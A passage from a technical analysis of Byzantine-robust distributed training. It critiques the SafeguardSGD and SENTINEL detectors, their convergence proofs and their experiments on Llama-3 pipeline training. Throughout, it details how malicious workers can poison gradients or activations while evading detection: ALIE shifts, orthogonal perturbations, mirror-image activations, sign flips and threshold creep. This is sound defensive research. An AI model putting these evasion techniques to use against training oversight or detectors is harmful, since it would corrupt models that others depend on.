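The analysis assumes that an honest gradient is always within a distance $V$ of the true one. The threshold for $B_i$ is $4V\sqrt{T\ln(16nT/p)}$, where $p$ is the accepted probability of failure. With 50 workers, 10,000 steps and $p = 0.01$, the threshold is about $1{,}810\,V$, so a steady shift of $0.18\,V$ per step would just reach it by the end. In a run of a million steps, a shift of $0.02\,V$ would be enough. These thresholds are cautious, so if $V = 1{,}000$, ALIE's shift of length 300 would go unnoticed for about 6,000 steps of the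 10,000-step run.

There is no error floor in the guarantee. Apart from constants and logarithms, reaching an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ takes

$$\frac1\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\gamma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps. Ordinary SGD accounts for the first two terms, and the paper proves that no algorithm can avoid the third. When $\varepsilon$ is small, 7 attackers among 50 workers about double the number of steps, and 12 nearly quadruple it.

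Deep networks do not have convex losses. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports that a simple attack made ByzantineSGD flag most honest workers, diverge or reach a very poor model when training a ResNet. Its algorithm, SafeguardSGD, adds up each worker's gradients over a short and a long window and resets each total when its window ends. It picks as a reference a worker whose total is within a threshold distance of the totals of more than half of all workers. It then removes any worker whose total is more than twice that threshold from the reference. The threshold grows with the square root of the window length.

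Over a window of $W$ steps, the errors that undetected workers add to the average have a total length of at most order $\gamma V\sqrt W$, up to a logarithmic factor. The square-root growth matches the divergence calculation, but $V$ measures the noise across all coordinates, which in the million-parameter example is 1,000 times the noise in one coordinate. SafeguardSGD reaches a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $(\gamma^2+1/n)/\varepsilon^4$. With added random noise, it also escapes saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but the loss still falls in some direction. The guarantee for escaping them takes $d$ times as many steps, so for a large network it is of little use for a run of realistic length.

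### The SafeguardSGD experiments

The tests used ResNet-20 and ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Training on the honest workers' gradients alone gave 91.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD, two windows (%) | Coordinate-wise median (%) | Geometric median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE, shift of 0.3 | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
| Gradients 1,000 steps old | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 |
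| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 |

The 2019 experiments used shifts larger than the vote-count formula allows, but the attack in the ALIE row stayed within the limit. For 4 attackers among 10 workers, the formula allows a shift of about 0.43. The attack used a shift of 0.3 and still lowered the median's accuracy by 70 percentage points.

The accumulation is visible in one run, where a Byzantine worker behaved honestly for half a pass over the data and then started the ALIE attack. Before the attack, its distance from the reference total grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as an honest worker's does. Once the attack began, the distance grew linearly, and the server soon caught the worker.

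SafeguardSGD removed all the attackers under ALIE and plain reversal. It removed none of the attackers that sent old gradients, but they barely reduced accuracy.

The experimenters tuned the attack in the last row to their own detector. If six workers send the gradient and four send $-0.6$ times the gradient, the average still points the right way but is only 0.36 times as long. SafeguardSGD caught none of the attackers, and accuracy fell by about two points. The same attack did more damage on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 60 percent, compared with 68 percent under ALIE. When the attackers changed the factor to $-0.7$, the server began to catch some of them and accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered.

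These results depend on well-chosen thresholds. The experimenters set them with an automated procedure that needs a trial run of the same task on an honest worker. A project that trains a large model once, on other people's machines, may have no such run.

### Turning the memory against the server

Centred clipping stores the previous aggregate but no long-run total for each worker. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* describes an attack that exploits this, called relocated orthogonal perturbation. The server broadcasts the model after every step, so an attacker who knows the step size can work out the previous aggregate. The attacker sends a vector close to that aggregate, plus a perturbation perpendicular to it and too short for the rule to clip. The poisoned result then becomes the reference for the next step.

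As a rough calculation, suppose 5 of 25 workers always send the previous aggregate plus a vector of length $r$ in a fixed direction. Together they move the aggregate by $r/5$ per step. If the honest workers' noise has length $R$, much larger than $r$, the rule shortens their messages by a factor of about $r/R$. When the aggregate is off by $u$, they therefore pull it back by only about $0.8\,(r/R)\,u$ per step. The two effects balance at $u \approx R/4$, which does not depend on $r$, so a smaller clipping radius slows the attack but does not reduce the final error. In the million-parameter example with $\beta = 0.9$, $R$ is about 229, so the aggregate settles nearly 60 away from where it should be. With $r=10$, it covers most of that distance in about 30 steps.

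This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, in which $R$ shrinks because the momentum is lengthened as the run gets longer. But momentum also helps the attacker, because the reference changes more slowly and perturbations at right angles to it keep pointing the same way. Checking angles would backfire, because with $\beta=0.9$ and a clipping radius of 0.1, the attackers' messages had an average cosine similarity to the reference of 0.77, compared with only 0.2 for the honest ones. The attack also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The proposed defence makes the reference harder to predict by splitting the workers into groups and clipping each group around the result from the groups before it.

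SafeguardSGD's totals are meant to expose perturbations that keep a steady direction, so this attack is stronger evidence against centred clipping than against memory in general.

### Honest workers who drift, join or leave

The guarantees for ByzantineSGD, SafeguardSGD and centred clipping all assume that honest workers draw from the same data distribution. If they don't, the differences between honest workers accumulate too. If a worker has unusual data and its gradient differs from the average by $0.05\sigma$ in some coordinate, it is $500\sigma$ away from the others after 10,000 steps, which is five times the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. The server can remove this worker and lose its data, or it can raise the threshold. To tolerate a steady difference, the threshold has to grow in proportion to the number of steps $T$, which lets attackers drift just as far.

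The noise in honest workers' updates may also change during training. If it doubles after the project has set a threshold at three standard deviations, the detector flags about one honest worker in seven instead of one in 370. If it halves, attackers can deviate twice as far as the threshold should allow. Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanently removing a worker a high-risk decision for a server that can make mistakes.

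SafeguardSGD can periodically readmit all workers, so that a worker can return after a temporary fault. In the experiments it readmitted them every six passes over the data and still performed well under ALIE. But each time the totals restart, attackers can drift by the permitted amount again. A run of 140 passes contains about 23 of these windows, so the permitted drift over the run is nearly five times ($\sqrt{23}$) what a single unbroken total would allow.

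Workers who come and go create the same problem. If an attacker can register under a new name every 100 steps, no total covers more than 100 steps, and the hidden drift in the one-coordinate example rises from about 100 to about 1,000. In the extreme case, a different group of workers is Byzantine at every step, so past behaviour doesn't help identify who is lying, and the lower bound for forgetful algorithms applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification, which is easier for a consortium of known institutions than for a project open to anonymous volunteers.

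## Does the guarantee for perturbed activations hold?

The guarantees described so far apply to data parallelism, where a server receives several estimates of the same gradient and can combine them. It can't combine the activations in a pipeline this way, because the replicas of a stage share their weights but process different text. Suppose four replicas process different sentences and output 2, −1, 5 and 0. The median is 1, but if all four pipelines continued with 1, the later layers would process a value that corresponds to none of the sentences, and the last stage would still compare the resulting predictions with the four original sentences.

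A project can still inspect each activation before passing it on. The approach in *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) is to have a second worker repeat the computation, so of 320 workers, 160 would train the model and 160 would check them. SENTINEL (Dolatabadi and colleagues, Pluralis Research, March 2026) avoids this duplication by comparing each activation with a running average. It comes with a proof that training still converges if attackers stay below the detector's threshold. The proof has several gaps. Most can be closed with standard tools, but closing the first changes what the proof guarantees.

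### How SENTINEL checks a stage

All messages between stages pass through verifiers, which are machines that the project itself runs and trusts. Verifiers don't need graphics processors. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the cost of a verifier at about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker that trains one stage of a 4-billion-parameter model.

Training begins with a warm-up in which only honest workers take part. In the main experiments, the warm-up lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps. During this period, each verifier starts an EMA of its stage's average activation, with a decay rate of 0.9, and a second EMA for activation gradients, with a decay rate of 0.8. After the warm-up, the verifier uses four distances to measure how far each new message is from the corresponding EMA.

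| Distance | What the verifier computes | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | The average gap between the message and the EMA, over all coordinates | Replacing the message with its mirror image on the other side of the EMA |
| Normalised Euclidean distance | The squared gap after rescaling both vectors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Multiplying the message by any positive number |
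| Sign flip ratio | The share of coordinates whose sign differs from the EMA's | Any change that leaves the signs alone |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | The gap between the two distributions of values along random directions | Putting the same values in a different order |

Exceeding the limit on any one distance is enough for a flag, so the four cover some of each other's weaknesses.

The verifier derives its limits from the deviations it accepted over the last 100 steps. Suppose a quarter of them were below 0.9, half below 1.0 and three quarters below 1.1. The interquartile range is then 0.2. With the conventional multiplier of 1.5, the verifier accepts deviations within $1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$ of the median, from 0.7 to 1.3, and flags the rest. It then adjusts the multiplier to reach a target rate of false alarms. In the main experiments, each stage had eight replicas, so the window held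 800 deviations, and the target for activations was 0.01 percent. A single outlier among 800 exceeds that target, so the verifier widens the range by 10 percent at a time, up to ten times. It narrows the range if there are too few outliers.

The verifier bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a deviation is about 100 times the threshold. It removes one violation from the count after 100 consecutive clean steps. Until the worker is banned, its false activations continue down the pipeline, and the verifier notifies the verifiers of later stages so that they don't flag honest workers for an upstream error. In the backward pass, verifiers replace the affected activation gradients with the stored EMA, and the flagged worker notices nothing unusual. If more than half of a stage's remaining workers fail the test at the same step, the verifier treats this as a change in the data and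 clears the flags.

The convergence theorem covers only workers that stay below the threshold. A worker that exceeds it moderately once every 101 steps is never banned under these rules, and its false activation reaches the later stages each time. Replacing the gradients limits the damage at those steps, but the theorem does not bound the remaining damage.

### The proof as published

The proof follows the first three steps of the argument described at the beginning: if the detector does not raise an alarm, the signal has changed only slightly, so the gradient error is small and training converges.

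Suppose a fraction $\gamma$ of the replicas at some stage are Byzantine, and each changes its activation by a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$. The stage's average activation then moves by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, and so does the EMA. The proof assumes that the detector's distance is Lipschitz with constant $L_\Omega$, which means that it changes by at most $L_\Omega$ times the combined change in the message and the EMA. An attack can therefore raise the detector's statistic by at most $L_\Omega(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. If $\tau$ is the margin between the honest value and the alarm, the attacker goes undetected when

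$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\tau}{L_\Omega(1+\gamma)}$$

The next step turns $\varepsilon$ into a gradient error. Let $L_\theta^{(s)}$ limit how strongly the output of stage $s$ responds to that stage's own parameters, and let $L_f^{(j)}$ limit how much stage $j$ can amplify a change in its input. The proof sets

$$\zeta = \gamma\, G_s\, \varepsilon, \qquad G_s = L_\theta^{(s)} \prod_{j>s} L_f^{(j)}$$

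The last step inserts $\zeta$ into a convergence bound for SGD with momentum:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{F(\theta_0)-F^*}{\alpha T} + \frac{C_2\zeta^2 + D\sigma^2}{\alpha}$$

The constants $\alpha$, $C_2$ and $D$ depend on the step size, the momentum parameter and the smoothness of the loss.

With a quarter of the replicas Byzantine, $\tau = 0.3$, $L_\Omega = 1$ and $G_s = 10$, the permitted change is $\varepsilon = 0.24$ and the gradient error is $\zeta = 0.6$, so $\zeta^2 = 0.36$. Halving $\tau$ reduces $\zeta^2$ to 0.09. The attack's contribution to the error floor is thus quadratic in $\tau$ for the squared gradient norm and linear for the norm itself. The paper's main text describes the size of the neighbourhood as directly proportional to $\tau$, which fits only the unsquared norm and leaves out the mini-batch noise.

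Dolatabadi and colleagues say that their bounds are not the tightest possible. They also say that the theorem assumes a fixed threshold, although the real one adapts, and that replicas behave honestly when they average their parameter gradients. The proof uses momentum SGD, but the experiments use AdamW. Such simplifications are common in optimisation theory and matter less than the problems in the argument.

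### An undetected change need not be small

The first step proves that a small change goes undetected, but the theorem needs the converse, that an undetected change must be small. The appendix derives that a worker can remain undetected "provided" $\varepsilon$ is below the limit, then wrongly restates this a few lines later as "only if".

Suppose a detector compared only the first number of each activation with the first number of the EMA. This distance is Lipschitz with constant 1, so with the values above, the theorem would limit undetected changes to 0.24. But an attacker could change all the other numbers by any amount without being detected.

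The mix-up also affects the advice Dolatabadi and colleagues draw from their theorem, that a detector with a larger $L_\Omega$ leaves attackers less room. But $L_\Omega$ only limits how strongly the detector can react to a change. To constrain an attacker, we need a minimum reaction, so that every change above a certain size is sure to raise the statistic.

The normalised distance has no such minimum. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) after normalisation, so the detector measures no distance between them. The sign flip ratio also ignores positive rescaling, and it doesn't satisfy the Lipschitz assumption, because it can jump from 0 to 1 when every coordinate of an activation moves from 0.001 to −0.001.

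The mean absolute difference does better because it is a true norm, apart from a constant factor. Let $h$ be the honest activation, $\hat h$ the one the attacker sends and $m$ the EMA. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\hat h - h\| \le \|\hat h - m\| + \|h - m\|$$

In the example with quartiles, the detector accepts activations up to 1.3 away from the EMA, and a typical honest activation is 1.0 away. An undetected attacker can therefore change the activation by at most 2.3, by sending a vector 1.3 from the EMA on the opposite side. The published formula gives a maximum of only 0.24, about a tenth as much.

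The published bound shrinks to zero with $\tau$, but the corrected one doesn't. Even if the detector accepted only activations at a distance of exactly 1.0 from the EMA $m$, the attacker could replace the honest activation $h$ with its mirror image $2m - h$, which is also 1.0 from $m$ but 2.0 from $h$. Activations differ from their average because texts differ, so further training won't necessarily reduce the size of the perturbations that go undetected.

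The other three tests might not catch a mirror image either. If honest activations are spread symmetrically around the EMA, mirrored ones have about the same normalised distance, sign flip ratio and Wasserstein distance. Activation gradients may be especially vulnerable because they can largely cancel out in the average, leaving the EMA close to zero. An attacker can then produce a near mirror image just by reversing the sign of its gradient. SENTINEL failed to detect sign reversal of activation gradients on all three datasets in the main experiments, which fits this explanation.

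The guarantee also depends on the choice of norm. In the main model, the activation for one sequence consists of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers. A perturbation with a mean absolute difference of 0.01 has a Euclidean length of about 10 if the attacker spreads it evenly, but about 10,500 if the attacker changes only one number. The rest of the proof uses Euclidean lengths, so a guarantee based on this distance alone has to allow for the larger value. The normalised distance would probably reveal such a spike, but the proof models the detector as a single distance, so it can't combine the two.

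The verifier also adapts its limits, calculating them from a history of all accepted deviations, including those of undetected attackers. An attacker who stays near the upper limit may therefore be able to raise it gradually. The theorem excludes this possibility by assuming a fixed threshold.

### How far a false activation spreads

Suppose we do have a valid limit on $\varepsilon$. The second step of the proof uses a formula for how much a false activation changes the gradient, and this formula is wrong even for a very simple network.

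Suppose a stage sends the number $h$ to a final stage that multiplies it by $a$, and the loss is $(ah)^2/2$. The activation gradient is $a^2h$. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to $h$, the gradient changes by $a^2\delta$, or $100\,\delta$ for $a = 10$. The proof instead multiplies $\delta$ by the derivative of the final stage, $a$, and gets $10\,\delta$.

The factor of 10 applies twice. The forward pass multiplies the error by 10, so the output and the loss gradient with respect to it are both off by $10\,\delta$. Back-propagation then multiplies the gradient error by 10 again. In general, the change in an activation gradient depends on second derivatives of the loss, which the published formula omits. If the stages are nonlinear, each stage's derivative also depends on the activation it receives, which adds further terms.

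For a false activation gradient, a product of first derivatives would be correct because back-propagation is linear in the gradient it receives, but the product would have to run over the earlier stages instead of the later ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues present only the case of activations and say that the results extend easily to gradients, but their formula is closer to correct for gradients than for activations.

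The formula also covers only the parameters of the attacker's own stage, whereas the convergence theorem needs the error in the full gradient. In the three-stage toy model at the beginning, worker 2 sent 2.2 instead of 2. The formula correctly predicts the resulting change of 0.2 in the gradient for worker 2's own weight, but the full gradient moved by 0.78, mostly because the gradient for honest worker 3's weight changed.

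To repair this step, let $K_s$ be the largest factor by which a change in the activation from stage $s$ can change the full parameter gradient of the same pipeline. An attacker further down the line adds its own error to whatever it receives, so in the worst case the errors add up. Averaging over the replicas then gives

$$\zeta \le \sum_s \gamma_s K_s\, \varepsilon_s$$

where $\gamma_s$ is the Byzantine fraction at stage $s$ and $\varepsilon_s$ the largest undetected change there. This version also removes an assumption. The published lemma treats perturbations as so small that the network responds linearly, which is hard to justify when an undetected change can be twice as large as the normal variation between texts.

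With attackers at a single stage, $K_s = 10$ and the corrected allowance of 2.3, the gradient error is $0.25 \times 10 \times 2.3 = 5.75$. Its square is about 33, compared with 0.36 in the published calculation. In SENTINEL's experiments, only honest workers run the first stage and the last two, so 13 of the main model's 16 stages are open to attack. If there were attackers at all 13, with the same values at each, $\zeta$ could reach 75.

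Finding a realistic value of $K_s$ for a large network is difficult. The obvious approach, multiplying limits on each stage's amplification, gives a product that grows very quickly. If each stage can amplify an error by a factor of 1.5, the 15 stages after the first can amplify it by $1.5^{15} \approx 438$. If the first stage is honest, the earliest attacker is at the second, and the factor is still $1.5^{14} \approx 292$. Because the amplification applies on both the forward and backward passes, the relevant number may be closer to $292^2$, or about 85,000.

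These are worst cases, because an error would grow that much only if it pointed in the most sensitive direction at every stage. If each stage instead shrank errors by 10 percent, only about a fifth of the original error would remain after 15 stages. Researchers could measure the actual amplification by adding small errors to a trained model's activations and recording how its gradient changes. These measurements would be a better guide to the danger than the product of upper limits, although they couldn't rule out an attacker finding a worse direction.

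### The momentum theorem at β = 0.9

The published convergence theorem holds only if we can choose certain constants so that $\alpha$ is positive and $C_1$ is negative. With the usual momentum of 0.9, no such choice exists.

The proof tracks the potential $F(\theta_t) + c\|v_t\|^2$, the loss plus a multiple of the squared momentum, and tries to show that it falls from step to step. It uses a free constant $\varepsilon_1$ (unrelated to the signal perturbation) to split the inner product of the momentum and the gradient into two squares. A large $\varepsilon_1$ keeps the gradient term small at the expense of the momentum term, and a small one does the opposite. Leaving out terms that only make matters worse, the two conditions are

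$$\alpha > 0:\quad \frac{\beta}{4\varepsilon_1(1-\beta)} < 1, \qquad\qquad C_1 < 0:\quad \beta^2 + 2\beta(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_1 < 1$$

The first requires $\varepsilon_1 > \beta/(4(1-\beta))$. Substituting this into the second gives

$$\beta^2 + \frac{\beta^2}{2} = 1.5\,\beta^2 < 1$$

so $\beta$ must be below about 0.82. For $\beta = 0.9$, the first condition requires $\varepsilon_1$ to exceed 2.25. The left side of the second is then more than $0.81 + 0.18 \times 2.25 = 1.215$, which is above 1.

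The true limit is stricter still, because $c$ appears in both conditions and can't be chosen separately for each. Write $x$ for the left side of the first condition, which must lie between 0 and 1. Eliminating $c$ then leaves

$$\beta^2 < \frac{x(1-x)}{1+x(1-x)}$$

The right side is largest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 1/5. The theorem therefore applies only for $\beta$ below about 0.45.

Dolatabadi and colleagues check their theorem by setting $\beta = 0$ and $\zeta = 0$ and recover the known rate for ordinary SGD. This check can't reveal a problem that appears only at higher $\beta$, or a mistake in the formula for $\zeta$. The printed $C_2$ also has an easily corrected sign error. It contains $-\beta/(4\varepsilon_3)$ where the preceding inequality gives $+\beta/(4\varepsilon_3)$. With the printed sign, $C_2$ could be negative, which would wrongly imply that larger perturbations help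 training.

The potential itself can work at high $\beta$ if the gradients are exact. *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* (2021) proves, for simple classifiers, that the loss plus a multiple of the squared last step keeps decreasing. The proof expresses the gradient in terms of the last two steps, which avoids splitting that inner product. But with mini-batch noise, the same rewriting leaves an error of order $(1-\beta)\sigma^2$ that smaller steps don't remove.

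A standard analysis avoids both difficulties. Liu, Gao and Yin (2020), in *An Improved Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum*, follow an auxiliary point slightly ahead of the model in its direction of travel:

$$z_t = \theta_t + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

Substituting the momentum update gives $z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\, g_t$. The auxiliary point moves as in plain SGD, except that the gradient is taken at $\theta_t$ instead of $z_t$. The two points are $\frac{\eta\beta}{1-\beta}\|v_t\|$ apart, so small steps keep them close.

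Their theorem assumes gradients that are correct on average, but the argument also works with an error $e_t$ of length at most $\zeta$, as long as the attacker chooses it before seeing the mini-batch noise of that step. Let $a_t = \nabla F(\theta_t) + e_t$, and let $D_t$ be the difference between the true gradients at $z_t$ and $\theta_t$. Smoothness then gives, on average over the noise of that step,

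$$F(z_{t+1}) \le F(z_t) - \frac\eta2\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2 + \frac\eta2\zeta^2 - \frac\eta2\Bigl(\frac12-\eta L\Bigr)\|a_t\|^2 + \eta\|D_t\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2L\sigma^2}{2}$$

If $\eta \le (1-\beta)/(4L)$, the squares $\|D_t\|^2$ add up over the run to at most an eighth of the sum of the $\|a_t\|^2$, plus $\eta L\sigma^2/4$ per step. The negative term in $\|a_t\|^2$ is large enough to cancel the first part. What remains is

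$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2\,(F(\theta_0)-F^*)}{\eta T} + \zeta^2 + \frac32\,\eta L\sigma^2$$

This holds for every $\beta \in [0, 1)$, and the attack contributes the same floor $\zeta^2$ as in plain gradient descent. The third step of SENTINEL's proof therefore has a sound replacement, but it requires a smaller step size. The largest step allowed at $\beta = 0.9$ is a tenth of that at $\beta = 0$. *Generalized Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum Methods for Smooth Optimization* (2026) also allows any $\beta$ below 1 and limits the step size to the same order, $(1-\beta)/L$.

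Ajalloeian and Stich show that biased SGD without momentum needs only finitely many steps to reach the neighbourhood that the bias allows.

Higher momentum reduces the immediate effect of a single false message on the update, which is multiplied by $1-\beta$, but it doesn't reduce the effect of an error that the attacker repeats at every step. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest, based on their theory, that higher momentum gives some protection against attackers, but their own limit on how far the EMA can move, $\gamma\varepsilon$, is the same for every $\beta$.

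None of this covers AdamW. Surendran and colleagues' theorem on biased adaptive methods doesn't cover it either, because the theorem excludes Adam.

### An honest majority at every stage

The theorem also assumes that fewer than half of the replicas at each stage are Byzantine. The inequalities above don't depend on this, but the detector does. If attackers are the majority at a stage, they dominate its average activation and the quartiles used to set its thresholds, and the verifier may misclassify their joint deviation as a change in the data.

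An honest majority across the whole project doesn't guarantee one at every stage. If a project assigns workers to stages at random, a few attackers may end up together by chance. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that with $p$ stages and $R$ replicas of each, the probability that any stage lacks an honest majority is at most $\epsilon$ if the total number of attackers satisfies

$$b \le \frac{Rp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac R2\ln\frac p\epsilon}$$

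The proof treats each worker as Byzantine with probability $b/(Rp)$, independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a bad draw at one stage, and summing these bounds over all $p$ stages gives the result. For 16 stages and a failure probability of 5 percent, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Replicas per stage | Workers in total | Attackers the lemma allows | Share of workers |
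|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | −13 | none |
| 16 | 256 | 19 | 7% |
| 32 | 512 | 102 | 20% |
| 64 | 1,024 | 294 | 29% |

The main experiments used the first arrangement, with eight replicas and 16 stages. The lemma gives no guarantee for this arrangement, partly because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for small groups. An exact count shows that with up to 12 attackers among 128 workers, random assignment leaves an honest majority at every stage at least 95 percent of the time.

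But the main experiments assume that 25 percent of the workers are Byzantine, which is well above 12 in 128. If each worker had a 25 percent chance of being Byzantine, at least one of the 16 stages would lack an honest majority about 86 percent of the time. By the lemma, a project would need 47 replicas per stage to tolerate this share of attackers. The experimenters avoided the problem by placing exactly two attackers among the eight replicas in each stage that was open to attack. A project couldn't do this without knowing who the attackers are.

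## What happened to the loss when attackers in a pipeline were not caught?

Dolatabadi and colleagues placed two attackers among the eight replicas of each open stage, so SENTINEL had the honest majority it needs. They could then measure how many attackers it misses and how much worse those attackers make the model.

The model was a Llama-3 with about 0.6 billion parameters, trained for 5,000 steps on 128 workers. Each step used 96 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a run covered about 490 million tokens, which is fewer tokens than the model has parameters. About a quarter of the attackers started at the same time, after the warm-up. All the attackers in a run used the same method.

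The table shows some of the results on C4, a collection of web text. Recall is the share of attackers that SENTINEL caught, and the losses are measured on held-out text at the end of training.

| What the attackers sent | Recall (%) | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations of all zeros | 100 | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100 | 3.841 | 7.675 |
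| Activations with random noise added | 91.7 | 3.830 | 3.892 |
| Activation gradients of all ones | 100 | 3.816 | 10.630 |
| Activation gradients replaced by "invisible noise" | 79.2 | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Activation gradients with every sign reversed | 0 | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Activation gradients with 1% of signs changed | 0 | 3.990 | 3.982 |

Without a detector, sending zeros leaves the model with a loss of 11.76, the same as guessing evenly among the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. With SENTINEL running, the loss ended between 3.81 and 3.84 under all twelve activation attacks. The recall percentages are consistent with a total of 24 attackers, so the project could ban almost a fifth of its workers and still train about as well.

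### The attackers SENTINEL missed

SENTINEL did not detect any attackers who flipped the signs of 1 percent of the entries in an activation gradient. The loss ended at 3.990, slightly higher than without any detector. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose 19 percent, from 45.6 to 54.1. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

Chance differences between runs are much smaller than this. Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated two of the activation attacks with five seeds each, and the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.004 for one and 0.008 for the other. SENTINEL caught the attackers in both, so nobody has measured how much the final loss varies when an attack is missed. But these results with SENTINEL running show that the same attacks raised the loss on all three datasets.

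| Change to the activation gradients | C4 | FineWeb | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.819 | 3.818 | 3.773 |
| Every sign reversed | 3.893 | 3.888 | 3.847 |
| 30% of signs changed | 3.944 | 3.941 | 3.901 |
| 10% of signs changed | 3.982 | 3.990 | 3.967 |
| 1% of signs changed | 3.990 | 3.989 | 3.990 |

SENTINEL caught no attackers in any of the attacks on C4 and FineWeb. On OpenWebText, it caught 16.7 percent of the attackers who changed 1 percent of the signs, but only 12.1 percent of the workers it flagged were attackers. These figures fit a total of 4 attackers and 29 honest workers flagged. The loss was higher than without the detector (3.957), perhaps because the project lost so many honest workers.

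The order of the rows is strange. Reversing every sign changes a vector by twice its length, while changing 1 percent of the signs typically changes it by only a fifth of its length, yet the smaller change did more than twice the damage. This may be partly because, when one replica in eight reverses its gradient, the average still points roughly the right way and only gets shorter, and AdamW largely corrects for the shortening. But this doesn't explain why changing 1 percent of the signs does more harm than changing 30 percent. Perhaps the code did something other than what the paper describes. If the results are right, the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to the damage, and the convergence theorem depends only on that size.

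Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that undetected attackers have a negligible effect on convergence. In their plot of detection score against final loss for more than 75 attacks, SENTINEL tends to catch the most harmful ones. On the three datasets, it caught every attacker in the runs where the loss would otherwise have reached 7 to 12. The attacks it missed completely or almost completely added 0.07 to 0.22 to the loss.

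Those increases are small compared with the damage in a ruined model, but they represent a lot of lost training. Unattacked runs on C4 reached a loss of 3.821 after 5,000 steps and 3.347 after 30,000. If the loss falls evenly with the logarithm of the number of steps, lowering it by 0.17 takes 1.9 times as many steps. The undetected attackers therefore wasted up to half of this run's training. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because loss tends to fall faster early on.

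A run of 5,000 steps can't show whether the gap would close or widen with more training. Some attackers also had little time to act. In two runs the paper plots in detail, one group began only at step 4,411.

The 30,000-step runs also don't isolate the long-run effect of a missed attack, because their final losses combine the effects of missed attackers, false alarms and the damage attackers did before SENTINEL banned them. Half of the workers at each open stage were malicious, but only one attacked in each round, with a randomly chosen method, and SENTINEL caught 86 to 92 percent of the attackers. The 0.6B model finished within 0.01 of the unattacked loss on all three datasets, while a smaller model, NanoGPT, finished 0.02 to 0.10 above it.

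### Why false activations usually do more damage

Without a detector, eight of the twelve attack methods on C4 did more damage when aimed at activations than at activation gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues give two reasons. A false activation reaches more of the model, as in the three-stage example at the beginning. Activations are also orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, so an attacker can change them more.

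The difference between corrupting activations and corrupting activation gradients is clearest when attackers send zeros. Zero activations erase everything the earlier stages have computed about the text, and the loss reaches 11.76. Zero activation gradients only stop the earlier stages from learning from that replica's batch. The other replicas still supply useful gradients, and the loss ends at 3.94.

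The small size of activation gradients can also make an attack worse. If an attacker replaces them with ones or adds ordinary random noise, the false values are much larger than the honest ones. Both attacks raised the loss above 10, while the same noise added to activations raised it only to 3.89. Old gradients also did more harm than old activations, even though an old gradient should be normal in size, so neither reason explains every case.

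### Mixed methods and attackers who know the detector

In a harder test, three of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious, and all of them began attacking at the same time, each with a randomly chosen method. SENTINEL caught 92 percent of them on C4 and FineWeb and 87 percent on OpenWebText. The final losses were within 0.013 of those from runs without an attack.

These percentages are consistent with 39 attackers, of whom SENTINEL missed three to five. The result therefore shows that a few missed attackers do little harm, but not what would happen if all 39 chose a method that SENTINEL misses, as attackers who had read the paper would.

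Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran the same test with one distance measure at a time to see whether SENTINEL needs all four. With the mean absolute difference alone, the loss on C4 ended at 3.883, but with any of the others alone it exceeded 6. In a test with old activations, they replaced the EMA, which retains information from earlier steps, with the average of the current step. The detector still caught every attacker, but only 23 percent of the workers it flagged were malicious, and the loss was 6.248, compared with 3.826 with the EMA.

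"Collusion" in these experiments means that attackers start at the same time. With three malicious workers in eight, detection remained effective until more than 60 percent of the attackers (about 22 percent of the workers at a stage) started together, after which false alarms increased sharply. The attackers in this test sent "invisible noise", a method inspired by ALIE that replaces a vector with random values based on its mean and standard deviation. The noise changes each time, so it lacks the steady direction that makes ALIE harmful.

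One attack does use knowledge of the detector. The attackers keep their own EMA with the same decay rate as the verifier's and send an old value of it, shifted towards a fixed target and disguised with a little noise. The loss reached 7.78 without a detector. When SENTINEL was used, it caught every attacker, and the loss ended at 3.835 for activations and 3.818 for gradients.

This is encouraging, but the attack is crude. Its messages are built around an average of past activations, so they contain very little information about the text in the current batch. The verifier also flags messages that are unusually close to its EMA, which may have exposed the attack's messages. A more dangerous attacker would start from the honest activation and change it as far as the thresholds allow. The theorem is about this kind of attacker, but none of the attacks in the paper adjusts its messages to stay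 just below the thresholds.

### Larger models and a run over a real network

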